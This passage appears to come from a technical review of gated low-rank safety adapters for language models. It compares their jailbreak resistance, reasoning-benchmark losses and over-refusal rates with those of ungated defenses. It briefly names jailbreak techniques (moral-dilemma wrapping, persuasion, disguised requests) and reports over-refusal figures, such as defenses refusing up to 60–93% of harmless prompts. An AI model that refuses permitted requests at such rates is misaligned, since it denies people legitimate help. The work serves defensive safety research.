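| Original model | 46.47 | – |
| Always-on adapter | 38.21 | −8.26 |
| Gate using layer 16 | 34.42 | −12.05 |
| Gate using layers 12, 16 and 20 | 41.93 | −4.54 |
| Transformer gate using layer 16 | 33.13 | −13.34 |
| Transformer gate using layers 12, 16 and 20 | 39.88 | −6.59 |
| Gate trained with classification loss only | 36.85 | −9.62 |
| Full method without the penalty on large updates | 40.26 | −6.21 |
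| Full method | 41.62 | −4.85 |

If the gate had been closed on these problems, every gated version would have scored about 46.47%, but even the best gated version solved 60 fewer problems than the original model. CLEAR sets no floor on the gate score, so the entire loss must come from gate scores above zero. On this model, the first premise of the zero-tax argument is false for mathematics.

The gate did much better on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. All gated versions scored within 0.3 points of the original model, while the always-on adapter lost about 6 points. MMLU results were in between, as the gated versions lost 1.1 to 1.4 points and the always-on adapter lost 2.2. The same gate can therefore range from nearly closed to well open depending on the test.

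The format of the tests may explain the difference, although this is an inference. *CLEAR* put five worked examples before each GSM8K and MMLU question but none before the TruthfulQA questions. A long prompt full of solved problems differs greatly from the requests in WildJailbreak, so the gate's score for it is hard to predict. GSM8K also requires the model to write out a solution, where one wrong step can spoil the answer, while MMLU only requires it to choose between four options.

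Both gates that used only layer 16 did worse than the always-on adapter, which has no gate. The simpler gate was 3.8 points worse, about twice the standard error of the difference, so chance could explain one of these results but is less likely to explain both.

A gate can only turn an adapter down. If the gated and always-on versions had the same adapter, one would expect the gated version to score between 38.21% and 46.47%. Scores of 34.42% and 33.13% suggest that the adapters trained with these gates were more damaging than the always-on adapter. (The alternative is that an adapter does more harm at partial strength than at full strength, which is possible but would be surprising.)

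There are two likely reasons, and *CLEAR* tests neither directly. The first is that the adapter may have grown during training to make up for low gate scores on harmful prompts. The GSM8K score is lower without the penalty on large updates, which fits this explanation, but the difference is only 18 problems.

The second reason is that CLEAR's adapter trains only on unsafe prompts, while the always-on adapter apparently trained on safe examples too, which would have taught it to keep answering ordinary requests. Recording the average gate score on GSM8K and the size of the update $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ for each version would show how much the first reason contributes. Training the gated adapter on safe examples as well would test the second.

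The same experiments show that a gate can cause less over-refusal on XSTest and still do far more damage to mathematical ability. Of the two simpler gates, the one that used three layers refused more of the safe XSTest prompts (14.4% compared with 11.6%) but scored 7.5 points higher on GSM8K.

### How often a gate can be wrong

For a gate that simply switches an adapter on or off, the expected safety tax is easy to calculate. If $f$ is the share of harmless problems that the gate wrongly flags, $J_{\text{off}}$ the accuracy on those problems with the adapter off, and $J_{\text{on}}$ their accuracy with it on, then

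$$\text{loss} = f\,(J_{\text{off}} - J_{\text{on}})$$

Suppose the adapter lowers the score by 8.26 points when it is on, as the always-on adapter did on Gemma. If the gate flags 2% of problems, the loss is less than 0.2 points, which would be too small to detect on GSM8K. If the model refuses every flagged problem, $J_{\text{on}}$ is zero, and a model that solves 80% of the problems loses 1.6 points. Rare mistakes are therefore tolerable, and the loss depends mostly on what the adapter does when the gate is wrong.

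With the same adapter, a loss of 4.54 points would require the gate to flag 55% of GSM8K problems. CLEAR's gate is continuous and its adapter is different, so 55% isn't an estimate of its error rate. But it suggests that the loss comes from the adapter being partly active on many problems or from an unusually damaging adapter, and probably not from a few false alarms.

### ERR's gate and unfamiliar attacks

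Chua and colleagues tested harm detectors on four unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak. Detectors from layers 20–24 of Llama scored 0.62 to 0.77, compared with 0.09 to 0.20 for those from early layers. The researchers also applied each detector to hidden states from other layers. The late detectors still worked on hidden states from earlier layers, while the early ones did better on the raw token vectors than on hidden states that already included context. The researchers take this as a sign that the early detectors had learned surface patterns.

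ERR's late-layer detectors generalized better than the probes of Wang and colleagues, which failed on unfamiliar prompts whether they used the first, middle or last layer. In Llama, the probes' accuracy on AdvBench rose from 23% at the first layer to 42% at the last, which is still poor. ERR's detectors may have generalized better because they had different training data, including moral dilemmas.

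The results leave two possibilities for ERR's gate at layer 12. The first is that layer 12 behaves like the early layers, in which case the gate would give many unfamiliar attacks a score of only 0.1 or 0.2. Since ERR stopped every attempt with two of these four jailbreaks in the Llama safety tests, its adapter would then have to be effective at a fifth of its full strength or less. That would be good for safety but bad for the zero-tax argument, because harmless requests with similar scores would also get an update strong enough to change the answer.

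The second possibility is that detection has already improved by layer 12, and the gate opens properly on these attacks. Chua and colleagues report ranges for the early and late layers but don't separately discuss layer 12, which ERR uses. The gate scores for the jailbreaks in the safety tests would show which possibility is right.

All the prompts in this test were attacks, so even a perfect result would provide little evidence about the safety tax. A detector that gave every prompt a score of 1 would also get a perfect detection score, but it would keep the adapter on all the time. Testing the zero-tax argument requires measuring how high the detector scores harmless prompts, including mathematics and code.

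### One decision for a whole answer

The third premise concerns how long the gate's decision holds. CLEAR makes one gating decision per prompt, which is an advantage for an ordinary mathematics problem. The request doesn't become harmful halfway through the solution, so a correct decision at the start remains correct.

A gate that decides again at every token has many more chances to make a mistake. If it raises a false alarm on one token in 10,000, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a 10,000-token solution is

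$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

SafeRI's gate has this weakness, though each false alarm switches the adapter on for only a limited number of tokens. A gate that decides only once has fewer false alarms, but each one affects the entire solution.

A small constant leak is also more likely to change a long answer than a short one. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of rounding differences between ways of running the same model, 32% of 150 answers had diverged after 64 tokens and 60% after 128. GSM8K solutions are much shorter than the solutions reasoning models write, so a leak that makes no difference on GSM8K could still matter on competition problems. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that a late divergence has less effect on the final answer, because most of the reasoning is already complete.

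The premise is weakest in conversations. A user may ask for homework help after a question that the gate scored as harmful. If the gate uses the whole conversation, the earlier question could keep the adapter on for the homework. If it uses only the latest message, it may miss a harmful purpose spread over several messages. *CLEAR* covers only single requests. Chua and colleagues test multi-turn attacks, but they don't report testing whether reasoning recovers once a conversation returns to a harmless subject.

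## Reasoning accuracy measured after gated safety training

Two papers, *CLEAR* and Chua and colleagues' paper introducing ERR, report mathematics scores for safety adapters with a continuous gate. Only *CLEAR* also trained the same backbones on the same dataset without a gate, so it provides better evidence of how much reasoning ability a gate preserves.

### CLEAR compared with ungated training

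Every version of the model was trained for one pass over WildJailbreak. The always-on adapter had the same rank, adapted matrices and learning rate as the gated one. The scores in the table are medians of three runs, in percent. Attack success was measured on HarmBench. The two refusal columns show how often answers began with a standard refusal phrase, one for XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts and the other for its 250 safe prompts.

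| Model and training | Attack success | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct**, original | 32.25 | 88.50 | 2.80 | 75.06 | 66.76 | 52.47 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.00 | 94.00 | 10.80 | 66.34 | 63.86 | 48.28 |
| Always-on adapter | 0.00 | 82.50 | 6.40 | 66.72 | 64.18 | 50.46 |
| CLEAR | 0.50 | 92.50 | 4.80 | 73.46 | 63.62 | 52.63 |
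| **Gemma-2-2B-it**, original | 9.50 | 48.50 | 4.80 | 46.47 | 56.68 | 53.13 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 90.00 | 5.20 | 38.06 | 55.48 | 47.99 |
| Always-on adapter | 1.00 | 88.50 | 4.40 | 38.21 | 54.52 | 47.16 |
| CLEAR | 0.00 | 96.00 | 9.60 | 41.62 | 55.40 | 53.19 |

On Llama, the always-on adapter lowered GSM8K accuracy by 8.3 points, while CLEAR, the gated version, lowered it by 1.6, avoiding about 80% of the loss. On Gemma, CLEAR avoided about 40%. The always-on adapter did no better than full fine-tuning on mathematics, unlike the adapters trained by Xue and Mirzasoleiman and by Mou and colleagues.

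The gate did not protect Llama's accuracy on MMLU, which fell 3.1 points with CLEAR, slightly more than with either kind of ungated training. Gemma's accuracy fell 1.3 points, about as much as with full fine-tuning. Over-refusal can't explain these losses, because the test program that *CLEAR* used scores MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four answer letters, without having the model write a response. Perhaps the gate opens more on MMLU questions than on word problems, or perhaps CLEAR's adapter harms factual knowledge more than arithmetic.

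A similar loss appeared in an older model. *CLEAR* added its adapter to P-SACPO, a version of Alpaca-7B with earlier safety training, and MMLU fell from 40.1% to 37.1%. (GSM8K was no help here, since the model solved only 6% of the problems to begin with.)

CLEAR was close to the ungated versions in safety on HarmBench, and it refused more of the unsafe XSTest prompts than the always-on adapter did. Llama with the always-on adapter refused fewer of these prompts than the original model, possibly because the scoring counts safe advice as compliance if it doesn't open with a refusal phrase. CLEAR refused fewer harmless prompts than the ungated versions on Llama, but on Gemma it refused 9.6% of them, twice as many as the original model and more than twice as many as the always-on adapter.

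*CLEAR* also includes Llama-3-8B-RR, a published model that keeps more ability. It was trained with a method that disrupts the hidden states of harmful requests. It scored 76.4% on GSM8K and 66.2% on MMLU, and refused only 2.4% of the safe XSTest prompts. But 15.5% of HarmBench attacks on it succeeded, compared with 0.5% for CLEAR.

A further experiment attacked Gemma's hidden states directly instead of its prompts. Depending on the layer, the attack succeeded against CLEAR in 0% to 18% of cases, against the always-on adapter in 31% to 54%, and against full fine-tuning in 22% to 47%. CLEAR also used a defense that pulls hidden states back toward those of harmless prompts, with a strength that depends on the gate score, so its result reflects the gate and this defense together.

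### CLEAR on the Qwen2.5 models

*CLEAR* repeated the test on four instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. Each cell gives the score before and after training.

| Model | Attack success | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 22.50 → 0.25 | 31.46 → 32.60 | 46.92 → 45.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.25 → 0.25 | 51.40 → 51.71 | 60.26 → 59.95 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.50 → 0.25 | 63.23 → 62.85 | 66.35 → 66.44 |
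| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.00 → 2.00 | 82.18 → 82.18 | 74.15 → 74.19 |

Over-refusal rose by 4.4 points on the 3B model and 2.4 points on the 7B model. Mathematics and knowledge scores barely changed on the three larger models, and the 7B model's GSM8K score was unchanged.

These are the best capability results for any gated adapter, but *CLEAR* has no ungated versions of these models. Qwen2.5-7B lost only about a point each on MMLU and MATH-500 with the always-on adapter that Mou and colleagues trained, so safety adapters may do little harm to Qwen models with or without a gate.

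### How much of a difference could be chance

A test samples a limited number of questions, so a model's score would change somewhat with a different set. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the difference between two models of similar accuracy is $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single model's accuracy. If the models were equally good, the difference would exceed 1.96 of these larger standard errors only 5% of the time. The last column of the table gives that threshold in points.

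| Test | Questions | Assumed score | Standard error | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 65% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 75% | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| XSTest, safe prompts | 250 | 5% | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Sample of any test | 100 | 92% | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Sample of any test | 100 | 60% | 4.9 | 13.6 |

CLEAR's 6.7-point GSM8K advantage over the always-on adapter on Llama is well outside the margin. The 3.1-point MMLU loss on Llama and the 4.9-point GSM8K loss on Gemma are also well outside it. CLEAR's 3.4-point GSM8K advantage on Gemma is just inside the margin, which widens to 3.7 points at that accuracy. None of the changes on the Qwen models exceeds its margin. The three trained versions of Llama differ by at most 0.6 points on MMLU, too little to rank them.

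These margins are somewhat too wide, because both models answered the same questions. CLEAR's loss of 1.6 points on Llama is 21 problems. By McNemar's test, a net loss of 21 could be chance if one model was right and the other wrong on more than about 115 of the 1,319 problems, or 9%. They probably differed on that many, since Du and colleagues found that changing only the number format made 19% of a small model's GSM8K answers switch between right and wrong. The Llama result is therefore compatible with no loss, but also with a loss of 3 points.

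Training also adds variation, because runs with different random seeds produce different adapters. *CLEAR* reduces this by taking the median of three runs, but does not report how much the runs differed.

### ERR compared with published defenses

Chua and colleagues compared ERR with its two backbones and several other defenses. Circuit Breakers trains the model to turn harmful hidden states into incoherent ones. RepBend pushes the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests apart, and RATIONAL teaches the model to write a safety rationale before it answers. The "step-by-step prompt" rows give results for the original models with an instruction to reason first.

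The attack column gives success rates for TRIAL (the researchers' own attack, which wraps a request in a moral dilemma), PAP (which uses persuasion) and DRA (which disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it). The over-refusal column gives the share of harmless but harmful-looking prompts that the model refused on XSTest, PHTest and FalseReject. The scores are in percent.

| Model and defense | GSM8K | HumanEval | MMLU | Over-refusal: XSTest / PHTest / FalseReject | Attack success: TRIAL / PAP / DRA |
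|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, original | 92.4 | 84.8 | 61 | 7 / 3 / 42 | 66 / 20 / 23 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 91.2 | 83.6 | 64 | 9 / 4 / 37 | 73 / 21 / 17 |
| Circuit Breakers | 84.4 | 84.0 | 53 | 2 / 58 / 93 | 13 / 14 / 0 |
| RATIONAL | 79.2 | 71.6 | 41 | 25 / 77 / 88 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| RepBend | 90.8 | 82.2 | 62 | 9 / 2 / 22 | 20 / 2 / 13 |
| ERR | 91.8 | 86.2 | 56 | 14 / 27 / 60 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
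| ERR, multi-turn data | 89.6 | 82.4 | 51 | 4 / 3 / 19 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| **Mistral-7B**, original | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49 | 1 / 0 / 11 | 44 / 41 / 50 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 75.0 | 69.4 | 51 | 5 / 2 / 9 | 36 / 48 / 50 |
| Circuit Breakers | 68.2 | 67.2 | 48 | 5 / 32 / 70 | 11 / 0 / 13 |
| RATIONAL | 63.4 | 40.4 | 34 | 26 / 73 / 88 | 5 / 0 / 2 |
| RepBend | 70.4 | 63.0 | 53 | 7 / 7 / 22 | 3 / 9 / 27 |
| ERR | 64.4 | 52.4 | 56 | 6 / 2 / 14 | 1 / 0 / 6 |
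| ERR, multi-turn data | 63.4 | 52.6 | 48 | 10 / 6 / 22 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

ERR stopped nearly all attacks on both models. With ERR, Llama kept almost all of its original mathematics and coding accuracy but refused far more harmless prompts on PHTest and FalseReject. Training on whole TRIAL conversations removed this over-refusal, but the MMLU score then fell to 51%. Mistral showed little extra over-refusal and a higher MMLU score, but lost 5.6 points on GSM8K and 13.6 on HumanEval.

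According to the appendix, the researchers reduced each capability test to 100 questions. A single run over 100 questions can only produce whole percentages, not a score such as 92.4%. Every GSM8K and HumanEval score in the table is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with averaging five runs over the same 100 questions. One run over 500 different questions would fit GSM8K but not HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. The researchers don't explain the decimals, so the five runs are only a guess.

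If the guess is right, the margin of error is between the margins for 100 and 500 independent answers, depending on how much the five answers to each question vary. The table gives both margins, in points, for ERR's changes from the original models.

| Score | Change | Margin with 500 independent answers | Margin with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | −0.6 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Llama, HumanEval | +1.4 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
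| Llama, MMLU | −5 | – | 13.6 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | −5.6 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | −13.6 | 6.0 | 13.5 |
| Mistral, MMLU | +7 | – | 13.8 |

Only the HumanEval loss on Mistral is outside both margins. The version with multi-turn data lost nearly the same amount, so an unlucky training run is an unlikely cause. The GSM8K loss on Mistral, the MMLU loss on Llama and the MMLU gain on Mistral could all be due to chance. The GSM8K score on Llama barely changed, but that doesn't rule out a real loss of several points. ERR's extra over-refusal on Llama is clearer, at 24 points on PHTest and 18 on FalseReject.

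The attack success rates come from a sample of 100 StrongREJECT prompts, some of which may also be in ERR's training data.

GPT-4o judged whether the answers to all three capability tests were correct. HumanEval normally runs the code, and a judge that only reads it might accept a function that fails its tests. This affects every row, but not necessarily equally.

### What ERR's baselines can show

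Chua and colleagues downloaded the models for Circuit Breakers, RepBend and RATIONAL, which other researchers had trained on different data. They did not train a fully fine-tuned model or an always-on adapter on ERR's data. Because their table compares whole training methods, ERR's 12.6-point lead over RATIONAL on GSM8K could come from the gate, the training data, or teaching discussion where other methods teach refusal.

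The attack comparison also favors ERR on TRIAL, because ERR's training data consist of TRIAL dilemmas and the other defenses were not trained on any. PAP and DRA are fairer tests. For Llama, ERR did best or tied for best on both.

RepBend, an ungated method, preserved ability well. On Llama, its three capability scores were within 3 points of the original model's, and it refused fewer harmless FalseReject prompts than the original. On Mistral, it kept all of the mathematics accuracy and lost 3 points on HumanEval, while ERR lost 13.6. RepBend stopped fewer attacks, but the table doesn't support the idea that a safe model needs a gate to remain good at mathematics.

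Llama kept more of its coding ability than Mistral, possibly because a Llama model wrote all of ERR's training targets. Generating a second set of targets with Mistral would test this.

The measured effect of other defenses on accuracy also differs between papers. In *CLEAR*, Llama-3-8B-RR gained 1.3 points on GSM8K. In the ERR comparison, Circuit Breakers, which disrupts hidden states in much the same way, lowered both GSM8K and MMLU scores by 8 points. The backbones are different versions of Llama 3, and the second comparison uses small samples. Still, the effect is less settled than either paper alone suggests.

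### Which checkpoint the researchers choose

Fine-tuning produces a series of checkpoints, and whether a safety tax appears can depend on which one is chosen. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, studied this for fine-tuning on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, which may make a model less safe. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with two adapter ranks and two choices of adapted matrices, and tested every model after each of five training passes. They also applied Safe LoRA, a method by Hsu and colleagues that projects a task adapter's updates to preserve safety.

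The table gives their results for models fine-tuned on GSM8K. Llama Guard 3 checked each model's answers to 1,840 unsafe prompts, and the harmful rate is the share of answers it marked as unsafe.

| Model | Method and chosen checkpoint | GSM8K | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary adapter, most accurate | 68.46 | 6.93 |
| | Safe LoRA, safest | 49.73 | 2.50 |
| | Safe LoRA, most accurate | 67.78 | 3.18 |
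| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary adapter, most accurate | 76.80 | 7.03 |
| | Safe LoRA, safest | 70.96 | 5.11 |
| | Safe LoRA, most accurate | 81.58 | 5.86 |

On Llama, Safe LoRA appears to lower mathematics accuracy by 19 points if the researcher picks the safest checkpoint, but by less than 1 point if the researcher picks the most accurate one. The harmful rates of those two checkpoints differ by only 0.7 points. On Qwen, Safe LoRA raises or lowers accuracy depending on which checkpoint the researcher picks.

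Neither *CLEAR* nor Chua and colleagues report how safety and accuracy change during training. In *CLEAR*, the always-on adapter reduced the attack success rate on Llama to zero. An earlier checkpoint of that adapter might have matched CLEAR's 0.5% while losing less accuracy in mathematics. A fair comparison would measure each method's accuracy at the same level of safety.

The safety score can also depend on the model's writing ability. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions, some began to answer harmful requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Results also varied with the test used. Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on GSM8K was safer than the original model on one set of unsafe prompts but less safe on another.

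Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45.9% on GSM8K in the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues and 92.4% in the one by Chua and colleagues. Vishnubhotla and colleagues extracted the final answer with fixed text patterns and acknowledge that format differences may have lowered their scores. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the answers. With strict answer extraction, a fine-tuned model's score can rise or fall by many points because it writes the last line differently, even if its reasoning is unchanged. *CLEAR* also counts only exact matches on GSM8K, so part of the loss from ungated training could come from changes in answer format. Reading a few dozen failed answers would show how much.

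### Learning rates and data

A poorly chosen learning rate can make one method look better than another. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) re-evaluated ten LoRA methods with thorough tuning and found that the standard version often matched or beat its successors. Adapters may also be more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which trained models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, an adapter scored 3.4 points lower at its preset learning rate than at its best one. The difference for full fine-tuning was 0.2 points.

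*CLEAR* used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for both adapters and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning, with no sign of a search over other values. Using the same rate for both adapters may make their comparison unfair. The optimizer, AdamW, takes steps whose size depends little on the size of the gradient, so each step changes the matrices of both adapters by a similar amount. The gate then multiplies the gated adapter's effect on the output by a score. At a score of 0.5, each step changes the model's behavior half as much as it would with the always-on adapter, which in effect trains faster. This could explain some of the always-on adapter's extra damage to reasoning.

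Multiplying the finished always-on adapter's update by a constant, such as 0.5, for every prompt would be a simple control that separates these effects without new training. If the scaled model were still safe and scored about 73% on GSM8K, CLEAR's advantage would come mostly from a weaker update. If the model became unsafe or its accuracy stayed low, that would be good evidence that the gate's ability to tell prompts apart matters.

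The amount and kind of training data also affect how much reasoning accuracy a gate can preserve. *CLEAR* trained on 261,559 examples, and its always-on adapter lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 8.3 points. Mou and colleagues used 4,000 examples, and their always-on adapter lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.2 points. The tests and Llama versions also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the data alone. Still, a developer with a small, well-chosen dataset may lose too little accuracy to justify a gate.

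### Reasoning models and harder tests

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a gated low-rank safety adapter on AIME or GPQA, or on a reasoning model released in 2026. *CLEAR* acknowledges that its experiments use relatively small open models and that the results may not carry over to frontier systems.

Chua and colleagues compare two ERR models with three large reasoning models, Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Qwen3-32B. The TRIAL attack succeeded against the reasoning models 6% to 46% of the time and against the ERR models at most 3% of the time. However, the reasoning models scored 76% to 84% on MMLU, compared with 56% for ERR, and refused at most 8% of the harmless FalseReject prompts, compared with 60% for ERR on Llama. None of the reasoning models was trained with ERR, so the comparison doesn't show how ERR would affect their reasoning.

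The closest evidence comes from *UpSafe°C* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which tests a related design whose added modules are much larger than low-rank adapters. It uses a linear probe on each layer to find the layers that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. In those layers, it freezes the original feed-forward block and adds full copies of it, called safety experts. A small router sets how much each block contributes. The experts train on 1,000 harmful requests with safety reasoning, and then the router alone trains on the same requests plus 915 harmless ones.

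They tested the same three reasoning models as Xue and Mirzasoleiman and used ordinary fine-tuning on the same dataset as a baseline. The safety column shows the share of answers, averaged over four tests, that GPT-4o did not put in the most harmful of five categories. Higher is better in every column, and a high XSTest score means little over-refusal.

| Model and training | Safety | XSTest | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
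|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-Qwen-7B**, original | 54.47 | 86.40 | 60.75 | 77.40 | 73.90 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.34 | 68.00 | 57.99 | 75.80 | 69.51 |
| UpSafe°C | 89.82 | 74.40 | 65.04 | 84.40 | 76.46 |
| **R1-Distill-Llama-8B**, original | 60.67 | 92.80 | 68.35 | 71.00 | 70.37 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 85.37 | 80.40 | 68.53 | 76.00 | 69.51 |
| UpSafe°C | 86.52 | 82.80 | 72.00 | 78.40 | 76.70 |
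| **R1-Distill-Qwen-14B**, original | 63.17 | 93.20 | 83.47 | 88.00 | 85.97 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.00 | 86.00 | 80.26 | 86.00 | 77.56 |
| UpSafe°C | 91.76 | 86.40 | 83.54 | 89.20 | 85.37 |

UpSafe°C made all three models much safer with no loss in mathematics, but it increased over-refusal by 7 to 12 points. In an appendix, the models show no systematic decline on AIME 2024 and 2025 when the router is shifted toward or away from the safety experts.

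MATH-500 scores rose by 7 points on two of the models after gated safety training. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the margin of error for a difference on 500 problems is about 5 points. If the router had used only the original blocks, the scores would have matched the original model's, so the safety experts must have taken part in solving the problems. They seem to have helped, perhaps because their training examples contain careful reasoning. This would also fit the baseline results, where ordinary fine-tuning lost at most 2 points on MATH-500 and gained 5 on the Llama model. By contrast, Huang and colleagues saw losses of over 40 points on the same test after training on refusals with one fixed sentence of reasoning. The content of the safety data may therefore matter more for mathematics than the router does.

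The available evidence on gated low-rank adapters in 2026 models covers only over-refusal. In *AEGIS*, Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026) trained gated adapters for six models that take spoken requests, including Gemma 4 E4B. As in ERR, a gate in a middle layer controls adapters in later layers. But the adapters switch on only if the gate score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise the model is identical to the original.

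For Qwen2-Audio, one of the six models, the paper compares the gated adapter with the same late-layer adapter left on for every request. Over-refusal on a spoken version of XSTest rose by 5.3 points with the gate and by 21.9 without it, and both versions gave unsafe answers to at most about 2% of the attacks. This shows clearly that a gate can prevent unnecessary refusals. The result was worse for Gemma 4, where over-refusal rose by about 10 points even with the gate. The paper reports no scores for mathematics, knowledge or coding.

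*MoGU V2* (2025) describes another design, which would limit the damage to long answers even when the gate is wrong. It places routers in the upper half of the model's layers but uses them only for the first few tokens of an answer, and the original model generates the rest. In a 10,000-token solution, nearly all the reasoning would then come from unmodified weights. This could be a weakness in a reasoning model, because the first few tokens only begin the chain of reasoning, and whether the model gives harmful help would still depend on the original weights thousands of tokens later.
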